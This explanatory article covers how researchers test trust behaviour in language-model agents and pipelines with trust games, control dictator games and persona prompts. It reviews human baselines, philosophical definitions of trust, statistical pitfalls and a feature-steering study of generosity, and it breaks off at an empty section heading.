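# Testing trust behaviour in language-model agents and prompted pipelines

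## Trust games and prompted agents

A trust game is an experiment from behavioural economics. One player may give money to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies the amount given, and the stranger may return some of it or keep it all. Economists have used the game since the 1990s to measure trust between people. More recently, researchers have replaced one or both players with large language models to test whether a model, given a role and some imaginary money, trusts others as people do. Some also study systems in which several models pass work to one another, where misplaced trust causes practical problems.

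In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to play characters based on short descriptions. One character is Emily Johnson, an analytical and introverted 28-year-old software engineer in New York whose parents are both teachers. In the game, she has $10 and an online partner, and neither knows who the other is. If she gives the partner N dollars, the partner receives 3N and can then choose how much to return. The model has to say how much Emily would give.

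The model writes some reasoning in character and names a sum to send. On most of the models, most characters sent something. With GPT-4, then a leading model, one character sent all $10 and said it strongly believed in the goodness of humanity. Another, an analyst, sent only $5, saying it knew nothing about the other player.

A single trust game can't show why an agent sent $5. The transfer could reflect trust, generosity, a habit of splitting round numbers in half, or imitation of the many published papers in which people send about half.

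### The investment game

The trust game goes back to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995), which called it the investment game. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first, the trustor, chooses an amount *s* between 0 and 10 to send, and the experimenter triples it. The second, the trustee, then chooses an amount *r* between 0 and 3*s* to send back. The players never meet, play only once and decide anonymously, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment gives the trustee a reason to send money back.

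Many later versions, including the one Xie and colleagues used, give the trustee no starting money. If the trustor sends *s* dollars and the trustee returns *r*, the trustor ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 3*s* − *r*. For example, if the trustor sends $5, the trustee receives $15. If the trustee then returns $7, the trustor ends with 5 + 7 = $12 and the trustee with 15 − 7 = $8. (Under the 1995 rules, the trustee would also have the original $10 and end with $18.) Each dollar sent adds two dollars to the joint total, so the pair ends with $20 instead of the $10 they would have had if the trustor had sent nothing. The trustor gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives.

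Suppose both players care only about their own money, and both know this. A trustee holding $15 gains nothing by giving any of it up, so *r* is zero whatever *s* was. The trustor can work this out beforehand and sends nothing. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player's choice is the best one at every point the game could reach. Both players end up with less money than they could have had.

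In their review of the method, *Trust Games and Beyond*, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) explain why economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. The trustor gives up money voluntarily and gains only if the other player chooses to reciprocate. Both measures also pick up plain kindness, so careful studies add control games such as the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot send anything back.

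### What people do

Most people do not play the equilibrium, which is to send nothing. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the 1995 experiment, lists the choices of all 32 trustors. Two sent nothing, five sent everything, eleven sent $5 or $6, and the rest sent other amounts between $1 and $8. The mean was $5.16.

Trustors lost about 50 cents each on average. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, close to the worked round above, while those who sent the full $10 got back $10.20. Berg and colleagues then showed these results to 28 new pairs before they played. Although the new trustors could see that many trustees had kept the money, they sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, a difference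 well within chance. They gained an average of $1.10.

Thirty-two pairs of Minnesota undergraduates are a weak benchmark for human behaviour in general. Several language-model studies quote human figures from Johnson and Mislin's (2011) *Trust games*, a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent 50% of their money, with averages of 52% in North America and 54% in Europe. Trustees returned an average of 37.2% of the money available to them, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. At that rate, when the amount sent is tripled, trustors get back about $1.12 for every dollar they send.

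Average results vary widely between experiments. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin on 84 replications, treats each study's average as one data point. It cites one experiment in which trustors sent 31% of their money and another in which they sent 76%. Differences in procedure accounted for between a third and two fifths of the variation in the data. The 2011 analysis found that the amount sent depended on whether the experimenter paid participants at random and on whether the counterpart was simulated. The share returned depended on the multiplier, on whether participants played both roles, and on whether they were students. "The human 50%" is therefore one value in a wide range, and a researcher who compares a model's average with it should check that the human studies used similar rules.

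Individuals also differ, and their choices cluster at a few amounts rather than forming a bell curve around the mean. *The determinants of trust*, a study with large representative samples in six countries, found that trustors sent an average of 6 units out of 10, but 40% of them sent exactly 5, 28% sent all 10, and 5% sent nothing. A model that sent 6 every time would match the average without reproducing this distribution.

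### How a language model becomes a player

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number). It starts from a text called the prompt and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In this research, an agent is a model given a role, instructions and choices to make, and sometimes a memory of earlier rounds or tools such as a calculator.

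The prompt for a trust game tends to have several parts. Developers usually put standing instructions first, in a system prompt, which shapes everything the model writes afterwards. The system prompt often includes a persona, a written character for the model to play. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 personas from a template covering name, age, gender, address, job and background. In several conditions they also told the model to "completely forget that you are an ai model". The game text follows the system prompt and gives the rules, the question and any required answer format.

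The same model parameters produce the engineer's answer and the police officer's, and only the prompt differs. The $10 exists only as text in the prompt, so no money changes hands.

Before the software picks a token it can sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities, through a setting called temperature. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

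$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the options that were already more likely. If "5" is 1.5 times as likely as "10" at temperature 1, the split is 60 to 40 when those are the only candidates. At 0.05, the ratio becomes 1.5 to the twentieth power, and the software picks "5" more than 3,000 times as often as "10".

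Researchers use both ends of this range. Xie and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 to get more diverse decisions. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), a study of whether models act on the beliefs they profess in character, used 0.05 so that others could replicate the results. The choice affects how the spread of answers should be interpreted. If the model replies with a bare number, a hundred replies at 0.05 may all be $5 even when the model only slightly favours that amount.

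Sampling is also the main reason one model can answer the same prompt in different ways. When the model writes out its reasoning first, chance affects every word. A reply that opens with faith in people may end near $10, while another reply to the same prompt may focus on the risk of trusting strangers and end at $5. Any single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution. A researcher needs repeated draws from each persona to tell how much of the difference between the engineer and the chef comes from the characters and how much from chance.

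The last step is to extract the amount sent from the model's reply. Xie and colleagues let the model reason at length and close with a sentence such as "Finally, I will give 5 dollars". *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* lists the permitted whole-dollar amounts in the prompt and asks for a numeric response. Free text lets researchers read the model's reasoning, but it may contain several sums, and a script can pick up the $15 that the trustee would receive instead of the $5 sent. The reply may also give an impossible amount, so Xie and colleagues report a valid response rate, the percentage of personas whose amount stays within the $10 available. Most of their models scored high, with a small Llama model as the exception.

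The set of transfers a trustor can choose from also matters. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) allowed transfers of 0, 4, 8 or 12 points out of 12, so a trustor could not choose an even split. This is a drawback because *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that model trustors mostly sent nothing, everything, or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth.

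### Joining several models

A researcher can test one model against a script, as in the multi-round games in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, where fixed rules determine what the trustee sends back. Any change in the trustor's behaviour is then a response to a known partner. If a second model plays the trustee, the experiment becomes a small prompted pipeline, a system in which one or more models, each steered by written instructions, pass their outputs along.

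In the repeated game that Xie and colleagues ran, the number from one model's reply fills a blank in the other model's prompt. The trustor's next prompt lists what it gave and what it got back, and states that it again has only $10. In one pair of GPT-4 agents, the trustor sent $7 and received $10.50 in the third round, then sent $8 and received $12 in the fourth. The trustee was returning half of the tripled sum each time. The trustor described this correctly in its written reasoning in round three, but in round four it wrote that the trustee was returning half of the investment, when the true figure was one and a half times the investment. The transfer still went up. The trustee did not receive the mistaken description, because only numbers passed between the models. In a pipeline that passes along whole messages, the next model would have received the false statement as part of its instructions.

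Joining models also changes the statistics. If the trustor happens to send $3 instead of $7, the trustee gets a different prompt, and the difference affects every later round. Seven rounds from one pair are therefore not seven independent observations, and the unit to repeat is the whole run. Joining models also makes it harder to attribute a result to one component, since editing one model's prompt can change the behaviour of another model whose prompt stayed the same.

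Most pipelines outside the laboratory involve no money. For example, one model might write code, a second review it, and a third decide whether to release it. Trust then takes the form of reliance, which shows in whether the reviewer runs the code before accepting it.

### Why researchers run these tests

Much of the interest comes from social science, where recruiting people is slow and expensive. If models behave enough like human subjects, researchers could try out an experiment or a policy on simulated people first. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building such simulated people, called "digital twins", by prompting models to respond as a particular person would. It contains the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, including a trust game with a hypothetical $5. The game is a demanding test because each twin should send what its own human said they would send,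 and a plausible average across the sample is not enough.

Other researchers study the model itself. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) uses the trust game to compare two model families. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested the default expectations of 20 models, including GPT-5.2. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share of the money a trustee would return next. They then generated five new exchanges from the answer and asked again, for 30 iterations, until the influence of the starting examples had faded and the model's own assumption remained.

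People who build teams of agents need to know whether the members rely on each other sensibly. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* calls for work beyond games designed around the constraints of human experiments, and for more study of significant economic cooperation among AI agents. Members of a team don't need to resemble people, but they do need to be useful to each other. A reviewer is no help if it accepts everything, and it doubles the cost if it redoes all the work. The aims of simulating people and building good agents can also conflict. If people send less money to some groups than to others for no good reason, a faithful simulation has to reproduce that bias, but an agent that approves loans should not.

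## Choosing what the test is meant to show

These aims can conflict, so a researcher has to decide before writing the prompt what "the agent trusts its partner" will mean. Suppose GPT-4, playing a software engineer named Emily Johnson, sends $5.

The most modest claim is that Emily's choice resembles the choices people make in her position. A claim about disposition is that the model has a steady tendency to rely on others, and that the $5 is one sign of it. People who build pipelines usually care about reliance, meaning that one component acts on another's output without checking or redoing the work. Some readers will take the sentence to be about attitude, meaning that Emily (or GPT-4) has the same attitude towards the partner that people have towards someone they trust.

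One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that had memorised the published experiments might match people's choices without having any tendency of its own. A model that sent all $10 under every prompt would have a very steady tendency, but its spread of answers would be unlike any human sample's. A script that copies new code straight into a release relies completely on whoever wrote the code, but nobody would say the script has an attitude.

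Testers also need to establish whether a disposition belongs to the model alone or to the model and persona together. It belongs to the model if it persists when the persona changes, and to the two together if it persists only when the rules are reworded.

### Whose trust, and in whom

In the trust game, one player shows trust and the other shows trustworthiness, but outside the game people confuse the two. A code reviewer that accepts everything is very trusting, which makes it untrustworthy. Its users may still trust it, but that is their behaviour, not the reviewer's. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* excludes people's trust in AI from its experiments because that relation is one-way, with a person relying on a tool that typically gets nothing in return.

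In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish a developer relying on an agent, an agent relying on another agent, and an organisation relying on the whole system. Their example is a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it works and whether it fits the surrounding code. If an agent commits the same patch without review, a tester also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do and whether the agent would make the same decision next time.

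Reliance can also pass through an intermediary. A developer who approves an architecture document and never rereads it still relies on the agent that wrote it, through the code that another agent builds from the document. The framework is conceptual, and no experiment has tested it yet, but a tester can use it to record at the start who relies on which output and whether anyone looks at that output before it takes effect.

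### What the definitions ask for

Xie and colleagues take their definition of trust from *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau and colleagues, 1998), a review of trust research across psychology, sociology, economics and organisational behaviour. The review defines trust as a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another person intends or will do. The trustor expects something good and is willing to be worse off if that expectation is wrong. Rousseau and colleagues add, in a passage excerpted in the blog post *what is trust* (2011), that trust is "not a behavior" or a choice, but an underlying condition that can cause such actions or result from them. On this definition, Emily's $5 is at most a sign of trust. Xie and colleagues' term "trust behavior" refers to the act rather than the psychological state.

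Economists deliberately define trust as a behaviour. *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) distinguishes this behavioural tradition, which studies choices in games, from a psychological one, which studies expectations, intentions and feelings. But the behavioural definition in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust* (Fehr, 2009), which follows the sociologist James Coleman, also includes an expectation. A person trusts when she voluntarily puts resources at someone else's disposal, without any legal commitment from them, expecting to benefit. She must be better off if the other person proves trustworthy, and worse off if not.

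According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about the factor. The usual starting point is Annette Baier's 1986 remark that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed her. Baier argues that the trustor counts on the other's goodwill. Richard Holton argues that the trustor treats the other as a responsible person and is ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley requires only that the trustor believe the other has a commitment to do something and will do it.

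According to "risk-assessment" theories, trusting someone is simply relying on them because the risk looks low. Critics object that these theories fail to distinguish trusting a friend from relying on a clock. An agent that stops checking a good coder's work could easily count as trusting the coder under a risk-assessment theory, but it is much less clear that it could under Baier's or Holton's theory.

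Betrayal may be too strict a criterion for trust. Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophy paper, points out that most of the literature skips over the second possibility. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post feels let down, not betrayed. An editor might feel betrayed by an author who sends a promised article to a rival journal, because that arrangement depended on loyalty. Coders and reviewers in a pipeline look more like the football team, so a tester interested in the philosophers' sense of trust could look for a response to being let down rather than betrayed.

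### Two operational tests

A researcher can't tell from any of these definitions what to count. Xie and colleagues propose two conditions for trust behaviour. The agent must send a positive amount that is no more than it has, and the decision must make sense given its written reasoning. They added the second condition because an agent could send positive but random amounts. To apply it, they had each model write out its beliefs, desires and intentions (a scheme from older work on agent programming) before naming a sum, and then read what it wrote.

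Here is a complete program that plays the trustor:

```python
print("I know nothing about the other player, but most people "
      "return a kindness. Finally, I will give 5 dollars.")
```

The program meets both conditions. Five dollars is positive and within the limit, and the printed reason leads naturally to that amount. The amount isn't random, since it never changes. The conditions exclude random amounts and arithmetical confusion, but they don't exclude a fixed answer paired with a suitable reason. Experiments would have to show whether a language model's stated reasons are better evidence than this program's. An agent that gives purely out of kindness would also meet the condition on the amount, since Xie and colleagues take any positive transfer to imply that the trustor expects something back. Their case for human-like trust depends much more on the control games they run afterwards.

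Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, sets a harder test, built for a team game in which agents pay to check a teammate's answers and a wrong answer can be fatal. Chen asks that a behavioural sign of trust meet four criteria:

- It depends on history: with the model and task held fixed, behaviour changes with the partner's record.
- It is specific to the partner, and not a general mood towards everyone.
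- It is costly, so that relying on the partner is a real wager within the game.
- It is separable from competence: the agent can't be checking less just because it already knows the answer.

The requirement of history is important because, Chen argues, a model that had merely learned to save its coins would check less whatever its partner's record. Measuring checking also has some philosophical support, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past some point, the more a person monitors someone, the less she trusts them.

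The five-dollar program fails this test because it sends every partner $5, whether the partner has returned half or kept everything. Its transfer costs something under the rules of the game, so it meets the cost criterion, but only in the thin sense that any trustor does. Separability does not apply, because there is no change in the program's behaviour to explain.

But Chen's criteria also exclude cases that most people would call trust. The undergraduates in the 1995 investment game played once, with a stranger, and had no record to go on, so they could not have shown history-dependence however much they trusted. Chen's test measures trust that a partner has earned, while the one-shot game measures trust in strangers, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

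Four of the six models Chen tested learned to check much less when a teammate proved reliable, and Chen counts all four as forming trust. After that teammate had failed once, however, only two of the four aimed a larger share of their checks at it, while the other two went back to checking the whole team. If the criterion of partner-specificity is applied strictly to each model, those other two showed something closer to confidence in the group.

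A slightly longer program can meet all four criteria. It could keep a tally for each teammate, stop checking anyone who gives three correct answers in a row, and resume checking after an error. Its behaviour would then depend on history, be specific to each partner, and risk a loss in the game, and it would not depend on knowing the answers. Whether this counts against the test depends on whether trust is more than such behaviour.

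### Whether behaviour is enough

Fehr's best argument for a behavioural definition uses a two-choice version of the trust game. The trustor keeps $10 or sends it. A trustworthy partner sends back $15 and a greedy one $8, so a trustor who puts the chance of a trustworthy partner at *p* expects this much from sending:

$$15p + 8(1-p) = 8 + 7p$$

Fehr imagines two people. A puts *p* at 0.3 and sends the money, while B puts *p* at 0.4 and keeps the money. Sending is worth $10.10 on average by A's estimate and $10.80 by B's, so both think the gamble slightly favourable. It seems right to say that A trusted and B didn't, because only A accepted the risk. But if trust were only a belief about the other person, B would be more trusting than A.

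There is also a good argument that it is fair to judge a model's trust by its behaviour, since nobody observes the attitude directly in people either. Economists describe people in their experiments as trusting because they sent money, so a critic who demands more from a model is holding it to a stricter standard.

Still, the comparison is not quite even, because everyday life already gives strong grounds for believing that people have expectations of each other and dislike losing money. With a model, the transfer has to serve as the only evidence that such states exist.

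*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* offers the behavioural side some philosophical support by explaining the attitude of trust as a disposition to act in trusting ways. Its examples also show that a single act can mislead. A climber with nothing else to hold grabs the hand of a partner she doesn't trust, and soldiers surrender to an enemy they expect to shoot them. They act in a trusting way despite their distrust because they have no reasonable alternative. A test therefore needs to give the agent an alternative. A pipeline component that cannot check its input will rely on it every time, so its reliance is no evidence of a disposition to trust.

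The most serious objection comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), written about artificial agents long before language models. They start from the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that if "trust" just means judging a risk acceptable, the word adds nothing and economists should drop it. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that this would follow, but reply that trust includes a theory of the other party, with separate judgements of ability and willingness. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. He asks his son what the boy is like, not how probable an assault is, because the answer helps him decide both how worried to be and what to do about it.

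A defender of behavioural tests can accept most of this and widen the test. If an agent distinguishes a partner who can't do the work from one who won't, its precautions ought to differ. It might give the incapable partner an easier task and the unwilling one a stronger incentive, whereas the tally program would treat them identically. The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether an agent that passed even the wider test would still lack something.

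### Whether trust needs something at stake

Some accounts of trust require the trustor to be vulnerable or at risk. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) reports Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's view that cooperation can occur without trust when the trustor is not vulnerable. Their account of trust is a standard one in research on organisations. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes risk a prerequisite for people's trust in AI. It defines risk as a possible event that is undesirable to the trustor, and the trustor must also recognise that the event is possible and undesirable.

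The argument applies to Emily, whose $10 is a string of characters. If the partner keeps everything, nothing gets worse for GPT-4, and the next conversation starts as if the game had never happened. An agent that can't be worse off accepts no vulnerability, so by Rousseau and colleagues' definition it can't trust, however human its transfers look. Real payments would change this only if losing them mattered to the model. *Why AI cannot yet be trusted*, a forum post, uses a similar premise, that AI has nothing it can lose in a way that threatens its existence, to argue about whether people can trust AI. A reader could accept either conclusion without the other.

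One reply is that an agent with a task can waste effort and fail to reach its goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that any uncertain plan that depends on someone else involves trust, even if those are the only possible losses. In Chen's game, an agent can also run out of coins or die, and it acts to avoid both. Researchers do learn from people's answers to questions about imaginary money, but that comparison is a weaker reply because a person imagining a loss of $5 has lost money before.

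Whether behavioural data can show that an agent meets this condition depends on what "undesirable to the trustor" means. A chess program acts to keep its queen, which is at stake in the game, but it doesn't follow that the program itself has anything to lose. If stakes inside the task are enough, language-model agents can meet the condition, and so can the tally program. If the loss also has to matter to the agent in some further way, data on transfers or checks can't show that it does.

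Some philosophers have developed a notion of trust specifically for machines. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes the "e-trust" of Mariarosaria Taddeo and Giuseppe Primiero, which applies between artificial agents and makes the decision to trust fully rational. In Taddeo's version, an agent divides a partner's successes by its total attempts and trusts the partner if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Alberto Giubilini, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, questions the use of the word "trust" here. He says he can calculate whether a rope will hold him, but not whether a fellow climber will be willing to make the effort. In ordinary speech, though, Viehoff (2023) observes that people happily talk of trusting Google Maps or a phone battery. A person does the trusting in those examples, so they support the idea that a machine can be trusted but leave open whether it can trust.

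In a pipeline, the clearest loss usually falls on someone outside it. When a reviewing agent approves bad code, the software's users suffer, while the reviewer keeps receiving prompts as usual. The harm to users is a good reason to test the reviewer's reliance carefully, whether or not the reviewer can trust.

So the argument from stakes is strong against claims about attitude, especially when the evidence is a single game with imaginary money. It doesn't weaken claims about resemblance, disposition or reliance, which don't require the agent to mind losing. Chen makes the same distinction, using "trust" to mean restraint in checking and making no claim about "trust in its fuller human sense". The table lists what each claim would need.

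| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices resemble people's | The spread of choices matches a human sample under the same rules, and shifts as people's choices do when the rules change | The average matches but the spread doesn't, or the agent sends as much when the partner can return nothing, where people send less |
| The model has a stable disposition to trust | The tendency persists across repeated draws, rewordings, personas and related games, and predicts choices in a new one | A harmless rewording reverses the result, or choices in one game tell the researcher nothing about choices in another |
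| The pipeline relies on a given component | Other components could check its output and don't, and planted errors in that output reach the final result | Other components redo the work, or the final result stays the same whatever the component produces |
| The agent has the attitude people call trust | Reliance that responds to the partner's ability and willingness separately, a response to being let down, and a loss that matters to the agent | A simple tally of past successes accounts for all of its choices, or no outcome can leave the agent worse off |

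## Running a trust game with its control games

An agent that sends $5 may be trusting its partner, or it may be giving money away. To find out which, experimenters run a second game that differs from the first in one respect, such as whether the partner can send anything back, and compare the amounts sent. Xie and colleagues presented a set of these comparisons at NeurIPS in 2024. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date, but other researchers are still adapting the design.

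### The basic game

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4, four older OpenAI models and two families of open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model played the 53 characters at a temperature of 1. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people sent $5.97 on average. Most of GPT-4's characters sent more than that, while most of GPT-3.5-turbo-0613's sent less. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 had the lowest transfers of all the models, and Vicuna-7b, one of the smallest, had the highest.

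The amount sent is not enough to measure trust. Vicuna-7b sent more than any other model in the study, but it sent about the same amount when its partner could not return anything.

Xie and colleagues checked that models understood the money limit by counting valid replies, but a model that answered "5" to every question about money would score 100%. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* describes a stricter check, in which the researchers quizzed each chatbot on the rules before play and corrected wrong answers with worked examples. They then had the chatbot play 30 one-shot games against itself in a single request. This weakened their data because the chatbot could see its earlier transfers as it wrote the next one, and the 600 to 700 games per condition came from little more than 20 separate requests. They also found that GPT-4 sent much less without a character to play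 than the median of 70% it had sent as Xie and colleagues' characters.

Newer models differ from each other at least as much as the old ones did. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, three of them about trust. A trust index ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the 50% that people typically send. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. However, most of the games lasted ten rounds rather than one, so an agent had a selfish reason to build a reputation. The frontier models also played each condition only once, against scripted opponents.

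### Taking away the partner's reply

The standard control for generosity comes from *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004). One group of students played the ordinary investment game. A second group played a dictator game with the same starting money and tripling, but their partners could not return any money. Anything the senders gave in this second game must therefore have had a motive other than the hope of repayment, such as kindness.

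Under Cox's definition, which follows from this comparison, a transfer shows trust only if it is larger than the amount the sender would choose to give when nothing can come back. The excess exposes the sender to a loss they would regret if the partner kept everything. An experimenter therefore can't tell whether a $5 transfer shows trust without knowing what the same player would have given anyway.

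People gave away a good deal even when their partners couldn't send anything back. In the dictator game, 19 of the 30 people sent something, though tripling meant that each dollar the partner received cost the sender only 33 cents. The average sent was $3.63, compared with $5.97 among the 32 people whose partners could reply. Most of the difference was at the extremes. Without the possibility of a return, the number of people who sent the full $10 fell from 13 to 4, and the number who sent nothing rose from 6 to 11.

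Cox also ran a control for the second player, to measure how much people "return" when the first player never chose to send them anything. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated all three games online with participants in the United States. They found the gap between senders again but not the one between receivers, so the control on sending, which is the one that matters here, is better supported than the control on returning.

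In Xie and colleagues' version, GPT-4's characters sent an average of $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game. Subtracting one from the other gives the amount that the possibility of a return adds:

$$\text{people: } 5.97 - 3.63 = 2.34 \qquad \text{GPT-4: } 6.9 - 6.3 = 0.6$$

Xie and colleagues round the human averages to $6.0 and $3.6, which makes the human gap $2.4. The possibility of a return accounts for about 39% of what people sent and about 9% of what GPT-4 sent, so most of GPT-4's sending looks like giving. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but the effect is about a quarter of the human size.

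The data suggest that GPT-4 responds less than people do, but they don't settle it. The *p*-value for GPT-4 was 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.10 on the more usual two-tailed test. Cox's group sizes and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the human gap of roughly $0.40 to $4.30, which includes GPT-4's gap of $0.60. A similar rough calculation puts the difference between the two gaps at $1.70, with a standard error of about $1.05.

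Results for the other models were mixed. Three Vicuna models and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 had *p*-values between 0.33 and 0.50, so their transfers hardly depended on whether a return was possible. Llama-2-13b had a *p*-value of 0.03, but Xie and colleagues say it lacks the human pattern, presumably because it sent more when nothing could be returned.

The wording of the prompts also affects the comparison. In the trust game, Xie and colleagues wrote that the other player "can choose how much to return to you". For the dictator game they deleted that clause but didn't say that the other player couldn't return money. A person in Cox's laboratory knew this for certain, whereas the agent had to infer it from the omission. The tripled transfer is a well-known feature of the trust game, so a model that had read about the game could easily assume the missing step. Some of the $6.3 might then be trust,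 and the true gap would be larger than $0.6. Stating in the prompt that the other player can't return money would remove the doubt, and so would asking the agent afterwards how much the partner was able to send back.

The other detail is the starting money. Cox gave both players $10, so a sender who wanted equal outcomes would send nothing. Xie and colleagues' prompts mention no money for the partner. If the partner starts with nothing, equal outcomes require

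$$10 - s = 3s, \qquad s = 2.5$$

An agent that cared only about equality would therefore send $2.50 in a game where a person with the same preference in Cox's study would send nothing. Concern for equality can't explain all of GPT-4's giving, because a transfer of $6.30 leaves the sender with $3.70 and the partner with $18.90. Still, the human and GPT-4 dictator games weren't quite the same.

### Where the subtraction can go wrong

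Cox put different people in each group. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that studies of this kind compare groups, so they can't show how any one person's transfers would change. An average gap of $0.60 could come from every character sending 60 cents more, or from half the characters sending $3.20 more and the other half $2.00 less. Experiments on agents can easily avoid this problem, because the same character can play both games in separate conversations as often as the researcher likes, without remembering the last one. Xie and colleagues nonetheless used a test for independent samples, which ignores any pairing by character.

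One of Cox's referees suggested why someone might send less when a return is possible. A person might happily give $5 to someone who can't send money back, but hesitate to give it to someone who could share the profit and might instead keep it, because being let down would hurt. If so, subtraction understates trust, since a trusting sender first has to overcome that reluctance. Cox accepted the point but replied that it only makes the test conservative.

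Motives may also replace one another instead of adding up. A player could send half in the dictator game because half seems fair, and half in the trust game because she expects a profit. Subtracting one amount from the other would give zero trust, even though her reason for sending the money had changed. There are hints of this in GPT-4's written reasoning, where one character mentions "putting faith in people" in the trust game and another dwells on fairness and human kindness in the dictator game. Such text may not fully explain the choices, but a change of motive is a plausible alternative to the view that GPT-4 was mostly giving rather than trusting.

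A second referee raised a deeper problem with Cox's assumption that each person has stable preferences and applies them to whichever game the experimenter sets. People may instead have a stock of rules of thumb, with each game bringing a different rule to mind. Cox left this for later work. The objection seems stronger for language models, because they encounter the game only as text, so changing its rules always means changing the wording.

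### Finding generosity inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the overlap between giving and trusting inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose internal activity they could read and alter. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers in which many signals are mixed. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

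The researchers began with a dictator game in which the model divides $100. They compared two prompts that were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. On average, the model gave away 49.1% with the "generous" prompt, 22.1% with the "selfish" prompt and 46.4% with neither word. They then selected 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, that differed strongly between the two prompts and did so in the same direction across eight rewordings.

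To test whether these features cause giving, the researchers swapped feature values between the generous and selfish prompts. Most of the effect came from one group of features, which were relatively more active on reasoning problems than on quick judgements. Giving those features their values from the selfish prompt cut donations under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, while doing the same to an equally large random set of the remaining features cut them by 0.6 points.

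Finally, the researchers combined 655 of the features into a steering vector **f** and added it to the model's internal state **h** while it answered a prompt with no persona:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{f}$$

A positive α pushes the model towards the generous state and a negative α towards the selfish one. In a trust game, the unsteered model sent 16.4% of its money. With the same vector applied, it sent 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1.

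A direction derived entirely from a game without repayment can move trust-game transfers over most of the range between nothing and half. This fits the view that generosity and "trust" in these games rely on shared mechanisms, and it is further reason to doubt that a raw transfer measures trust alone. It doesn't show that generosity produced the original 16.4%, because making people feel generous would probably raise their transfers too, whatever their earlier reasons for sending money.

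It is also unclear what the vector contains. Some of the selected features favour particular words in the output. One promotes "split" and "50", and another "zero" and "0", which are also possible answers in the game. Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three short arithmetic puzzles with whole-number answers, and the answers barely moved, so the vector doesn't just shift numbers in general. It could still be a fairly shallow preference for even splits whenever the model divides money.

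The unsteered results from Zhang and colleagues show why controls have to match. Their two prompts differed in more than whether the partner could reply. The trust prompt had the model "send" money that would be tripled, while the dictator prompt had it "divide" $100 with no tripling, and the word "divide" alone may suggest a half. The model sent 16.4% in the trust game and 46.4% in the dictator game, so subtraction would give a trust score of minus 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues weren't trying to measure trust by subtraction, and their baselines shouldn't be used that way.

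Their method of recording answers is still worth copying. They had the model reply with only a whole number, took its ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts and averaged them, weighted by probability. This gives an average and a spread from one pass through the model instead of a hundred sampled replies. It wouldn't work for agents that reason in writing before answering, as Xie and colleagues' did.

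### Trusting a person at known odds

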